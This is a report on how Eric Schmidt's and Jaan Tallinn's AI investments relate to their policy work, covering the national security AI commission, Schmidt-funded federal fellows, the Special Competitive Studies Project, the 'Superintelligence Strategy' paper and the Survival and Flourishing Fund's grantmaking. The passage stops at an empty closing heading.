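Export controls and other measures against Chinese technology could have lowered the value of a fund that held Alibaba and Baidu, so the investment gave Schmidt a small reason to oppose policies he supported. It does not show that he exaggerated the Chinese threat to make money. It was also a tiny part of his fortune. Bloomberg reported that another Schmidt foundation held shares in Alibaba and Tencent. His spokesperson said that an outside manager had chosen them.

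The emails about a trip to China may be more serious. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic venture, asked the commission's staff whom Schmidt might meet there "in a personal capacity". A research director at the commission offered to help. The Schmidt Futures employee then assigned tasks, including writing a page on interesting companies in Beijing.

Special government employees are not allowed to have subordinates do private work on official time. But the government blacked out the names of the people given the tasks, so the emails do not establish that public employees did them. On the trip that November, Schmidt dined with Kai-Fu Lee, whose firm invests in Chinese AI, and appeared at an event with Neil Shen, then head of Sequoia Capital China. Nobody has shown that either meeting led to an investment.

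### The main recommendations

The commissioners chiefly argued that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment". They also proposed perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, and expected the government to spend hundreds of billions in the coming years.

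One proposal was to double federal funding for non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. This implied a starting point of $2 billion in 2022, close to the $1.7 billion that the Biden administration requested for civilian AI research that year, but funding would then have had to grow sixteenfold in four years.

The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. They proposed a White House council on technology competition, a college to train government technologists, and easier immigration for skilled workers. They also wanted a shared national research infrastructure to give universities and smaller companies access to computing power and data. They rejected a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons but said that only humans should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

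### Testing and evaluation

In *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, chapter 7 of the final report, the commissioners argued that the methods agencies used to test older equipment could not show whether an AI system would perform as intended. AI systems can fail unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions, attackers can manipulate them, and users may trust them too much or too little. The commissioners concluded that agencies needed "an entirely new type" of testing and evaluation.

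They wanted the Defense Department to test systems continuously, make testing tools more widely available, and build physical and virtual test ranges for AI. They asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to provide and regularly update standards, performance metrics and testing tools. They also called for more federal research on security, robustness and interpretability (how a system reaches its outputs). They said agencies should monitor systems in use and stress-test them aggressively, and that a system moved to a different setting might need retesting or retraining.

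These tests mainly check whether a government system works properly, including when someone attacks it. They are not dangerous-capability evaluations, so a system that reliably designed pathogens could pass them by working as its user intended. The commissioners worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats, but their testing plan was for systems that national security agencies bought or built. It would not have required a company to test a model before releasing it to the public.

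The chapter opens by warning that if AI systems are unreliable, leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. This is consistent with wanting more customers to adopt AI, but it is also a sensible reason for an army to test what it buys. Chien, who worked for a NASA laboratory rather than an AI vendor, supported the proposals at an event covered in MeriTalk's *Feds Offer Recommendations on Scaling AI*. The National Academies' *Summary* (2023) of a study on testing AI quotes the commission's call for new methods.

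Civil liberties groups thought the commission recommended too little. EPIC complained that the commissioners proposed no binding limits on how AI could be used. This complaint is better supported than Winters's claim that the commission made no specific recommendations to Congress to protect individuals from harm. EPIC's own account of the case lists several safeguards that the commissioners proposed, including mandatory risk assessments for government AI and an independent auditor.

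### What became law

Congress wrote 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence act for fiscal 2021, a former commission spokesperson told The Batch for its article *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. Examples include testing recruits for computational thinking, training human resources staff to develop AI talent, and funding AI research outside defence. The act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report, so these recommendations must have come from the commission's earlier reports.

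The same act contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, now in the U.S. Code (2024). One part required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which overlaps with the commission's later request for standards and metrics. Another created a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, similar to the shared infrastructure the commissioners wanted. The initiative had its own backers in Congress, and similar wording does not prove that the commission was responsible.

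Congress then approved chip subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* credits Schmidt and his associates with a major role in shaping the law and argues that his investments could benefit from it. A severe chip shortage and the concentration of advanced manufacturing in Taiwan had already given legislators strong reasons to act.

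### Did his investments shape the advice?

Schmidt's known investments stood to gain from some recommendations more than others.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on Schmidt's investments |
|---|---|
| Faster military adoption of AI | Positive, most directly for Rebellion Defense |
| More federal money for AI research | Positive but indirect |
| Subsidies for US chipmaking | Probably positive, though the size is hard to judge |
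| Shared computing and data for researchers | Mixed: cheaper for start-ups, but more competition for established firms |
| Better testing of government AI | Mixed: higher costs for sellers, but more willing buyers |
| Export controls and checks on foreign investment | Possibly negative for the Chinese fund |
| Training and recruiting government technologists | Small |

The commissioners approved the final report unanimously, with only Moore and Horvitz abstaining on the two chapters, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report* (2021). The votes therefore do not show that Schmidt pushed through the proposals that could profit him against resistance. Clyburn, Chien and Jose-Marie Griffiths, a university president, did not work for AI vendors, and they backed those proposals along with the rest. Their disclosure forms are also confidential, so outsiders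 do not know whether they owned AI shares.

Unanimity is limited evidence against bias, because a chair can influence which ideas reach a vote. The best evidence of bias would be a draft that changed after Schmidt intervened, to the benefit of a company he partly owned. EPIC obtained many of his emails, and its published summaries of them describe no such change.

The charge of influence is more convincing against the panel as a whole. Its members included executives of four large technology companies and several professional technology investors. They could be expected to favour government purchases and to be wary of binding rules, and the final report broadly reflected both preferences. Schmidt himself disliked early regulation. In an interview in December 2021, two months after the commission closed, he suggested waiting "until something bad happens" and then working out how to regulate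 it.

Schmidt's position does not fit the theory that AI investors promote costly rules to entrench their own companies. He and Work wrote that they worried only a few big companies and powerful states would be able to make the largest breakthroughs, and the shared research infrastructure was partly a response to that concern. If his financial interests influenced him, they probably led him to favor public spending and light regulation.

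There is a good case for putting people like Schmidt on such a commission. In 2018, a handful of companies held much of the practical knowledge of how to build and run large AI systems. A panel of retired officials and academics would have had to get that knowledge from the companies' lobbyists, whose interests are at least as strong and who can't be required to file ethics forms as commissioners can. Schmidt had run Google and knew how a large organisation adopts new technology and what it costs.

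But the government could have had that experience without letting the chair keep investing in AI companies. His expertise came from his career, and another AI start-up in his portfolio would have added little to it. Congress could have barred the chair from making new AI investments until the commission closed. It could also have required a public list of his AI holdings so that readers could judge the advice for themselves. Moore and Horvitz abstained from individual chapters, and the commission's work continued. A chair with investments across the AI industry might have had to abstain from much of the final report, so a pause in new investments is the more practical remedy.

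## Schmidt-funded staff and policy groups in Washington

Eric Schmidt's commission closed on 1 October 2021. His philanthropy was already helping to pay people who worked inside the federal government, and four days later he launched a private policy group run largely by former commission staff. He could do both without holding public office or filing an ethics form.

### How a donor can pay a federal official

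A criminal statute generally forbids federal employees to take a private salary for their government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 created an exception by letting agencies borrow people from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits, which can keep paying them. Cusick (2006), in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, a memo from the federal ethics office, reasoned that forbidding these salaries would contradict the act. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more.

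Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, was a limited liability company, and companies cannot lend staff to agencies. It instead gave money to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit founded in 1945. In 2021 FAS set up a "Talent Hub" that recruited fellows, placed them in agencies and supported them from a pool of donations. The chairman of FAS, Gilman Louie, had served with Schmidt on the commission, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*.

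eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) requires the lender to have employed the person for at least 90 days in a career position. That fits awkwardly with a fellowship that recruits outsiders for federal jobs, although FAS could have hired people early and also used other hiring routes. OPM, the government's personnel office, adds in its guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, that the side that benefits most should normally bear most of the cost, with exceptions when an organisation cannot afford its share.

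The conflict-of-interest rules have a larger gap. The statute that covered the commissioners also applies to borrowed officials, so a fellow from FAS had to stay out of decisions that affected FAS's finances. But the rule, as Cusick describes it, does not extend to the home employer's donors. A fellow could comply while working on something that affected a company Schmidt owned shares in, and might not know about the shares.

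### The White House science office

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, including AI. On 28 March 2022, Alex Thompson of Politico reported, partly from internal emails, that Schmidt's philanthropy had indirectly paid the salaries of two OSTP employees. More than a dozen others who worked there had been associates of Schmidt, according to a summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *Ex-Google CEO helped shape Biden’s Science and Technology Office*.

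"Associate" covers people whose ties to Schmidt are much looser than a salary. Winters notes that two OSTP officials kept part-time jobs at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre whose board Schmidt chaired. Eric Lander, who ran OSTP at the time, had previously led the institute. Biologists at the Broad would probably have been candidates for jobs in a science office even if Schmidt had not chaired the institute's board.

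The best-documented case is Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. In August 2021 Elaine Ho, who managed OSTP's workforce, wrote in an email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. According to Grassley (2023), a Republican senator who later took up the matter, Aidinoff joined OSTP as an FAS fellow, and after six weeks he became its acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended. The Schmidt funding was brief, but it helped bring in someone who soon held one of the office's most senior posts.

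OSTP's own lawyers objected to the arrangement. Rachel Wallace, then its general counsel, told Politico that the legal team was "increasingly concerned about the influence this organization was able to have", according to The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House*. The lawyers had "significant" ethical concerns because Schmidt had financial interests in areas that OSTP worked on, and they urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Wallace also filed a formal whistleblower complaint. Her account carries weight because assessing such arrangements was her job, and she raised the problem before any newspaper did.

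Lander had resigned on 7 February 2022, before the story appeared, for reasons unrelated to Schmidt's money. Scientific American's *Two Scientists Will Replace U.S. Science Adviser Eric Lander* reports that he resigned after the White House found he had broken its workplace conduct policy.

The White House replied that its ties to Schmidt were ordinary and that it had dealt with all the ethical issues. Schmidt Futures responded on the day of publication with its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), which said that OSTP was chronically underfunded, that agencies had used pooled philanthropic money for more than 25 years, and that Schmidt Futures was "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" paying into the FAS fund. It added that a neutral party administered the money and that Schmidt Futures had "no control over specific appointments, policies or agencies".

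Ho's email is hard to reconcile with that last claim. If a department could get Schmidt Futures to fund a named person, at least some of the money did not work like an anonymous pool. An innocent explanation is that officials chose Aidinoff first and then looked for someone to pay him. Schmidt Futures would then have had no say in the appointment, but it would probably have known whom it was helping, and Aidinoff would have known who was paying him.

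### How many officials, and doing what

In December 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials through the Federation of American Scientists. The Washington Times (2022) described these as two dozen jobs in the White House, but its list of employers includes the departments of Energy, Education, Transportation and Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission. At least six of the officials worked in an evaluation unit at the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings and purchasing.

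The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 fellows. FAS's website listed 22, and its annual report mentioned 10 placements in 2021. These figures count everyone FAS placed, including people whose pay did not come mostly from Schmidt. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks donors, FAS and Schmidt Futures both said that no funder provided more than 30% of the money. On that basis, Schmidt's share would have covered at most the equivalent of about seven of the 24 salaries.

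John Whitmer was the first of these fellows. At the Department of Education, he studied whether AI could automatically score a national school exam, according to an interview in the Federation of American Scientists' *I’ve always been around people who make a living by caring*. The Tech Transparency Project found that he also advised Schmidt Futures and sometimes appeared as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". His link to the donor was therefore close, but his work on exam scoring would not noticeably affect Anthropic's share price.

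A fellow at the immigration service worked on how immigration policy affects AI, which is closer to Schmidt's interests. Schmidt had long argued for admitting more skilled technologists, whom every AI company wants to hire. The Tech Transparency Project also suggests a link to Rebellion Defense, the military AI company Schmidt had invested in, which the project thinks had contracts with the service. Its evidence is an interview in which a Rebellion engineer recalled meeting some of the company's founders while working with the service on its computer systems. The interview does not establish that Rebellion had a contract, let alone that the fellow did anything for the company.

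Schmidt Futures also paid for an FAS project on reforming the Pentagon's budget process. FAS planned to produce, among other things, lists of candidates to serve on or staff a commission on the subject. A donor who pays for such a list influences who gets considered, even if officials make every appointment.

Charles Grassley wrote to ten agencies in January 2023 asking for the fellows' names, duties and written agreements. COSSA's *Sen. Chuck Grassley Seeking Information on Science Fellows*, a newsletter from a social science association, doubted that the inquiry would get far while Democrats held the Senate. The agreements have to state each assignment's goals and how conflict-of-interest law applies to it, so an outsider could use them to check whether any fellow worked on a matter that affected one of Schmidt's companies. Neither Politico nor the Tech Transparency Project identified an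 official decision that would have been different without Schmidt's money.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) on 5 October 2021 to make recommendations on American competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. He took the idea from a programme Nelson Rockefeller and Henry Kissinger set up in 1956 to define national goals. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became SCSP's chief executive, and at least 13 of the commission's other staff had joined him by 2022. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, became an adviser. They brought experience gained at public expense, and contacts in Congress and the Pentagon, to a private organisation that Schmidt chaired and funded.

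SCSP's launch announcement, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), describes SCSP as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another one, the Schmidt Innovation Fund. That nonprofit, whose full name is the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, invested in a fund linked to Hillhouse while Schmidt chaired the commission. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, reported that Schmidt was still SCSP's main funder. A 2026 directory entry, Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, lists the Schmidts' operating foundation as the parent instead, so the family may have reorganised its charities since.

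The Tech Transparency Project could not find a separate registration for SCSP with the tax authorities or the state of Virginia. SCSP is probably a limited liability company owned by the foundation. It calls its directors "managers", the usual term in such companies, and a charity that fully owns such a company can include the company's finances in its own tax return. This is legal, but it makes SCSP's budget harder to find. The foundation had assets of $1.6 billion in 2024, according to Granted AI, a directory of grant-makers, so SCSP does not need to please any other donor.

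US tax law penalises private foundations that lobby for particular bills, but it lets them publish nonpartisan analysis and answer a committee's written request for advice. SCSP's work consists mostly of reports, memos and events. Schmidt also appeared before Congress as its chair, the title used in his witness biography for a March 2023 House hearing, U.S. Congress' *Eric Schmidt, SCSP Chair* (2023).

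### What SCSP has published on regulation and testing

SCSP was initially sceptical of AI regulation. Its first newsletter called for a "nuanced approach" and warned against "national regulation FOMO", meaning that countries might pass laws for fear of missing out when others did. Winters, who wanted binding limits on AI, objected that an SCSP blog post had also attributed protective rules to "virtue signaling". Using that phrase criticises the motives of people who want regulation without addressing their reasons.

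In November 2023, the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory published a *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*. The framework proposed that regulators weigh the likely benefits and harms of each use of AI and concentrate on the most consequential ones. A system that screens hospital patients would get more attention than one that recommends films.

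This approach is quite different from dangerous-capability evaluation, because a general-purpose model that could help design a pathogen has no single "use" for a regulator to classify. Regulation by use tends to put the burden on the hospital or bank that deploys a model, while testing by capability puts it on the developer. An investor in developers might well prefer regulation by use. Many lawyers and economists with no shares in AI also prefer it, because they think existing regulators already understand their own industries.

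SCSP's proposals in the defence press have mainly concerned buying and using AI. It advised the second Trump administration to create a separate Pentagon budget for AI, software and automation (Defense Daily, *Eric Schmdit-Backed Foundation Advises New Tech Innovation Budget for DoD*). In September 2025 it called for a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach*). Companies that sell AI to the armed forces would gain from both proposals.

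### The AI+ Expo

SCSP's most visible activity is the AI+ Expo, which it has held in Washington every year since 2024. *Exhibit in 2027*, the prospectus for the next expo, advertises more than 18,000 registered attendees, 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors. Booths cost from $2,200 for a start-up to $50,500 for the largest.

In 2026 the exhibitors included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon Web Services and the departments of Defense and Energy, according to George Washington University. SCSP (2026) announced that Google had returned as a sponsor. SCSP's *schedule at a glance* listed speakers including the acting labour secretary, a federal communications commissioner, and executives from the chipmaker AMD and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin.

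Trade fairs where officials meet suppliers are ordinary in Washington, but this one is unusual because its host is a charity whose chairman invests in the industry on display. At the 2025 event, Schmidt described how he would defend a country with networks of drones. He said that many companies wanted to build them, that some were at the show, and that he wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to them. Forbes had reported in January 2024 that Schmidt had founded his own military drone company, White Stork, so the policy he recommended was closely related to his own business.

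Goldman describes protesters chanting outside during Schmidt's speech and a booth where the Red Cross asked whether AI makes wars better or worse. The event was free, open to anyone, and included critics, but SCSP designed it around adopting AI faster.

### Schmidt's statement to the Senate

In late 2023 senators held a series of closed "AI Insight Forums". Schmidt submitted a written statement, *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, to the forum on national security. He sounded more worried about the models themselves than the commission had been. He wrote that developers test a model after training it and then add guardrails, which a sophisticated attacker can easily remove. He expected capable models without safeguards to spread, at least on the dark web.

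He proposed setting thresholds in advance. Once a model showed some specified ability, he wrote, "we should stop and consider how to handle this new capability". He also thought some tests should stay secret, because publishing them could reveal the dangers being tested for. He did not say who would run the tests, which abilities should count, or whether the law should force a company to stop. The rest of the statement mostly repeats earlier requests, including the commission's call for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. That he had to ask again suggests that years of access had not persuaded Congress to spend the money.

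Schmidt disclosed some of his interests. He divided models into expensive frontier ones and cheaper "mid-tier" ones, many of them downloadable, and said he was an investor in many companies developing mid-tier models. He named Anthropic's Claude 2 among the frontier models without mentioning that he had invested in Anthropic. Senators could tell that he had invested in AI, but they might have concluded that he had backed only the mid-tier companies.

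The proposed capability thresholds would be harder on Mistral than on Anthropic, and Schmidt had invested in both. Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, so it can add safeguards to a model or withdraw it. Mistral lets people download some of its models and cannot recall those copies.

### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025 Schmidt published a longer argument, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They defined superintelligence as AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and assumed that a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state. They argued that rival states, knowing this, would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. The rivals could start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

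*Superintelligence Strategy* called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argued that the term already roughly described relations between the United States and China, and that governments should make the standoff more stable. It recommended that each side make clear what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and consider inspections. It opposed an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would see it coming and respond.

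The other two parts of the strategy are more conventional. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, governments should track advanced chips, and developers should protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and build in safeguards against misuse. To stay competitive, the United States should make more of its own AI chips and drones, bring AI into its armed forces and attract foreign scientists.

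The deterrence argument depends on three conditions. Each state must be able to see how close its rival is to superintelligence, which is much harder than seeing a missile launch. Sabotage must cause a long delay, but a developer could limit the delay by spreading its training across many sites and keeping copies of its work. And the victim must not treat an attack on a data centre as the start of a war. A defender of the paper could answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that even an uncertain threat would make governments more cautious. Schmidt made the case again in his 2025 Expo speech, describing a country only six months behind its rival that might bomb the rival's data centres to avoid falling behind for good.

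The authors had different interests at the time. Schmidt had invested in Anthropic and Mistral and had a drone business. Wang ran and partly owned Scale AI, which prepared training data for leading developers, evaluated models and worked for the Pentagon. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that creates tests for dangerous knowledge in AI models. He also advised Elon Musk's xAI and Scale AI, for a salary of one dollar and no shares.

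Wang and Schmidt would have gained most directly from the proposals on military AI and drones. Stricter controls on chips would probably have helped Anthropic and xAI by slowing their Chinese competitors. The emphasis on weapons and misuse made the Center for AI Safety's research look more valuable, though almost any researcher's writing about the importance of their own field has the same effect. Guarding model weights would have cost all developers money, and it conflicts with Mistral's practice of releasing many of its weights for free.

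The paper's central proposal is bad for investors in frontier developers. If governments accepted it, Anthropic's data centres would be potential military targets, and a foreign power could in effect veto the most ambitious system the company might build. An investor who cared only about the value of his Anthropic shares would be unlikely to publicise that idea. But he might not have worried much about it, since a government was far more likely to adopt the paper's spending proposals than its advice on sabotage.

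In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, although Schmidt and his co-authors had argued for keeping tight control of such hardware. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, and it too had access to the White House.

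## Jaan Tallinn's Anthropic stake and delegated grants

Jaan Tallinn led the 2021 Anthropic funding round that Eric Schmidt joined. He is much more pessimistic about AI than Schmidt, and in December 2026 he called for a halt to the training of new models. He also gives tens of millions of dollars a year to AI safety groups and related causes. Many of those grants go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a changing group of outsiders makes most of the funding decisions.

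### An $18 billion stake

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and, like Musk, stopped being a part-owner when Google bought the company in 2014. In early 2021, Dario Amodei approached Tallinn and others for money for his new company, Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). Tallinn led the $124 million Series A. *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) puts his stake at a reported $18 billion.

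That figure is unofficial, but it is plausible. Dina valued Anthropic at about $1.6 trillion at the end of its first trading week, which makes $18 billion about 1.1% of the company, slightly more than Schmidt's reported share. At Forge's Series A price, an investor who spent $42 million in 2021 and kept every share would have had about $14.7 billion after the listing. In proportion, Tallinn would have spent

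42 × 18 ÷ 14.7 ≈ $51 million.

That is about two-fifths of the round, which is plausible for its lead investor. The estimate assumes that he bought shares only in the Series A and has sold none. If he has sold some, he must have bought more originally. It is unclear whether he has sold any or promised any to charity, and his holding, like Schmidt's, is below the 5% disclosure threshold.

### A shareholder who wants training to stop

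Tallinn told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He said that AI's abilities are growing exponentially because AI is helping to build more AI, and that "that process needs to stop". He wants a moratorium during which companies could keep using their current models. He described the Trump administration's recent decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

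The BBC also mentioned critics who think the biggest developers call for rules to protect their lead, and others who think predictions of doom are a way to hype products. The first criticism is partly plausible here. If every company had to stop training but could keep selling its existing models, Anthropic would keep its customers and weaker competitors could not catch up. But Anthropic's $1.6 trillion valuation also reflects investors' expectations of better models, so a halt would probably cost Tallinn billions of dollars. His praise for the government's action is even harder to explain by self-interest, because the government held back a model from a company he partly owns.

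Tallinn also goes much further than Anthropic, because he wants the training itself to stop. Days before the interview, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had discussed how to design a limit on the industry. He argued against basing it on pretraining loss alone, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan thought such a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches skills such as coding and might be riskier.

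His warning does not explain why he bought the shares. He may have wanted to keep an eye on the company, as Musk did with DeepMind, or to help protect its safety priorities, as Omidyar Network hoped to. He might also have reasoned that Anthropic would find the money somewhere, so it was better for it to come from someone who cared about the danger. But as a well-known safety donor, he may have helped the new company attract researchers and other investors who would otherwise have hesitated. If so, his money sped up the race more than a stranger's would have.

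Calling for a moratorium in an interview also takes little effort, and Tallinn loses nothing if governments ignore the call, as they may well do. His grants are better evidence of what he is prepared to pay for.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

Tallinn also gives outside SFF, including a gift to the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies also fund. He once sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Of his funding channels, SFF has the most detailed public record. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process".

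An applicant usually first needs a "speculation grant", an early payment that makes it eligible for the main competition. Tallinn or one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers picks the "speculators" who approve these grants. The fund says speculators weigh its mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own judgement. Evaluators can admit an application without a speculation grant, but more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

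The evaluators, known as recommenders, then study the applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve recommenders. Six worked on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track, where "freedom" means avoiding concentrations of authority. The nine who agreed to be named included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI; the writer Zvi Mowshowitz; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former director of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded; and Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models.

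The membership partly changes from round to round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists six recommenders, of whom Mowshowitz, Solaiman and Nell Watson served again a year later.

For each applicant, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant has already received. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. They discuss the applicants with one another and revise their curves during the round.

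Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software combines the two sets by simulating many ways of dividing the money among the recommenders, each of whom spends it where their own curves are highest. The 2025 round added an imaginary recommender whose curves were the average of everyone else's.

### An example with $1 million

Suppose there are two recommenders, A and B, and three applicants: a laboratory that tests AI models, a group working on theory, and a group that campaigns against AI companies. All the numbers are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the value of a dollar falls in a straight line, so that the next dollar to a group that has already received *x* is worth

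*v* × (1 − *x*/*m*),

where *v* is the value of the first dollar and *m* is the amount at which more money becomes useless.

| Applicant | A's *v* and *m* | B's *v* and *m* | Grant if A directs $600,000 and B $400,000 | Grant if A directs $800,000 and B $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10; $500,000 | 6; $300,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Theory group | 6; $300,000 | 0 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
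| Campaign group | 0 | 10; $500,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |

Start with the case in which Tallinn's curves give A $600,000 to direct. A funds the laboratory first, since its first dollar is worth 10. When the laboratory has $200,000, its next dollar is worth only 6, the same as the theory group's first, so A splits the remaining $400,000 equally between them. Both are then at the same level:

10 × (1 − 400,000/500,000) = 2 and 6 × (1 − 200,000/300,000) = 2.

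B would also have given something to the laboratory if nobody else had. But A is already paying for it, so B gives the whole $400,000 to the campaign group.

The campaign group gets as much as the laboratory, even though A thinks the group deserves nothing. A committee that required agreement would have rejected the group. SFF wants this result and says the system generally favours work that excites at least one recommender over work that everyone finds acceptable.

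In the last column, only Tallinn's trust in each recommender changes. Moving $200,000 from B to A halves the campaign group's grant, even if Tallinn has no opinion about the group or doesn't know it applied. In practice, he would probably know roughly what each recommender tends to support.

### What Tallinn can still change

In 2025, Tallinn could make final adjustments to the grants after the simulation. He can also pay for projects that the process did not endorse, and the fund does not limit how much he and the recommenders talk. His written priorities guide the recommenders, who may also support work outside those priorities.

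The fund makes some grants outside its competition, without asking for applications. According to the fund's description, reproduced by Granted AI, these grants come from an "Initiative Committee" made up of Tallinn, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, so Tallinn helps to choose individual recipients.

Companies can apply to SFF alongside charities, and the fund decides case by case whether to give a company a grant or buy a stake in it. This process separates Tallinn from his giving, which is desirable because of his holdings, but the investments could add to those holdings.

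### Where the money went

The fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in its 2025 round, well above the $10–20 million it had expected. For 2026 it planned to distribute $20–40 million, partly through new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and technologies for enhancing human abilities. The upper figure would be about 0.2% of the reported value of Tallinn's Anthropic stake.

Eight organisations received recommendations of more than $1 million in 2025, and together they accounted for about a third of the total. The table lists them and four others whose work is relevant to testing.

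| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 | Tests models or works on testing policy? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2.04 million | Mainly forecasts how AI will develop |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64 million | Policy: polls the public and advocates regulation |
| MIRI | $1.61 million | Policy, but argues for a halt |
| SecureDNA | $1.50 million | No: screens orders for synthetic DNA |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31 million | No: runs a discussion forum and a venue |
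| Palisade Research | $1.13 million | Tests models, for example for hacking |
| RAND's technology and security centre | $1.02 million | Both |
| PIBBSS | $1.01 million | No: supports researchers from other fields |
| FAR AI | $0.92 million | Tests models and does technical research |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0.76 million | Policy |
| SecureBio | $0.75 million | Tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology, among other work |
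| METR | $0.55 million | Tests how well models act on their own |

Palisade, FAR AI, SecureBio and METR together received about $3.4 million, a tenth of the round. METR has evaluated Anthropic's models, so Tallinn, a large Anthropic shareholder, is helping to pay one of the company's outside testers. That is a clear conflict of interest, though the terms of the grant reduce it. The grant is for general support, so METR decides which tests to run. $428,000 of METR's $548,000 is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as METR raises an equal amount from others.

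FAR AI's terms are stricter. It has to raise four dollars elsewhere for each dollar of its $719,000 pledge, or almost $2.9 million to claim all of it. SFF says it wants to make groups less dependent on its own process, and it gives a boost to applicants who accept matching terms. Matching is a useful safeguard against dependence on Tallinn, as long as the other donors do not also own AI shares.

The three freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, against an expected $2–4 million. The three fairness recommenders directed only $1.8 million, less than the fund had planned. Tallinn may have trusted the freedom panel more, or the fairness panel may have found fewer applicants that it thought could use a lot of money. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the fund publishes each track's recommendations for every recipient but not Tallinn's curves or his adjustments.

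Fairness as a subject received more than 5% of the money, because recommenders often supported applications from other tracks. Applicants who said their work concerned fairness, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million.

### Did critics of AI companies get any?

The list of 2025 recipients does not include PauseAI, which organises protests for a pause in AI development, or ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The list covers most but not all of the round's grants, and a group may be missing because it never applied. However, PauseAI's American branch had got past the speculation stage in an earlier round and was having trouble raising money.

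Several recipients criticize AI companies or support scrutiny of them. MIRI's leaders think companies should not build superintelligent AI with current methods and want governments to stop them. AI Lab Watch (recommended for $371,000) publishes criticism of the safety practices of leading developers, including Anthropic. OAISIS ($251,000) supports whistleblowers inside AI companies, and the Tarbell Center ($783,000) funds journalism about AI.

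MIRI's grant is the most telling, because Anthropic shares would be worth little if the world followed MIRI's advice. Two MIRI leaders were recommenders, which makes this grant look the most like a favour among colleagues, but they sat on the main track, which accounted for only $46,000 of the $1.6 million. Nearly all the rest came from the freedom track. Most of the award was a matching pledge, so MIRI also had to persuade other donors.

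These grants count against the simplest version of the charge, in which an investor-donor withholds money from anyone who threatens the value of his shares. However, they are a small expense for someone with $18 billion in Anthropic, and they do not prove that Tallinn's investments have no effect on his giving.

### Holly Elmore's objection

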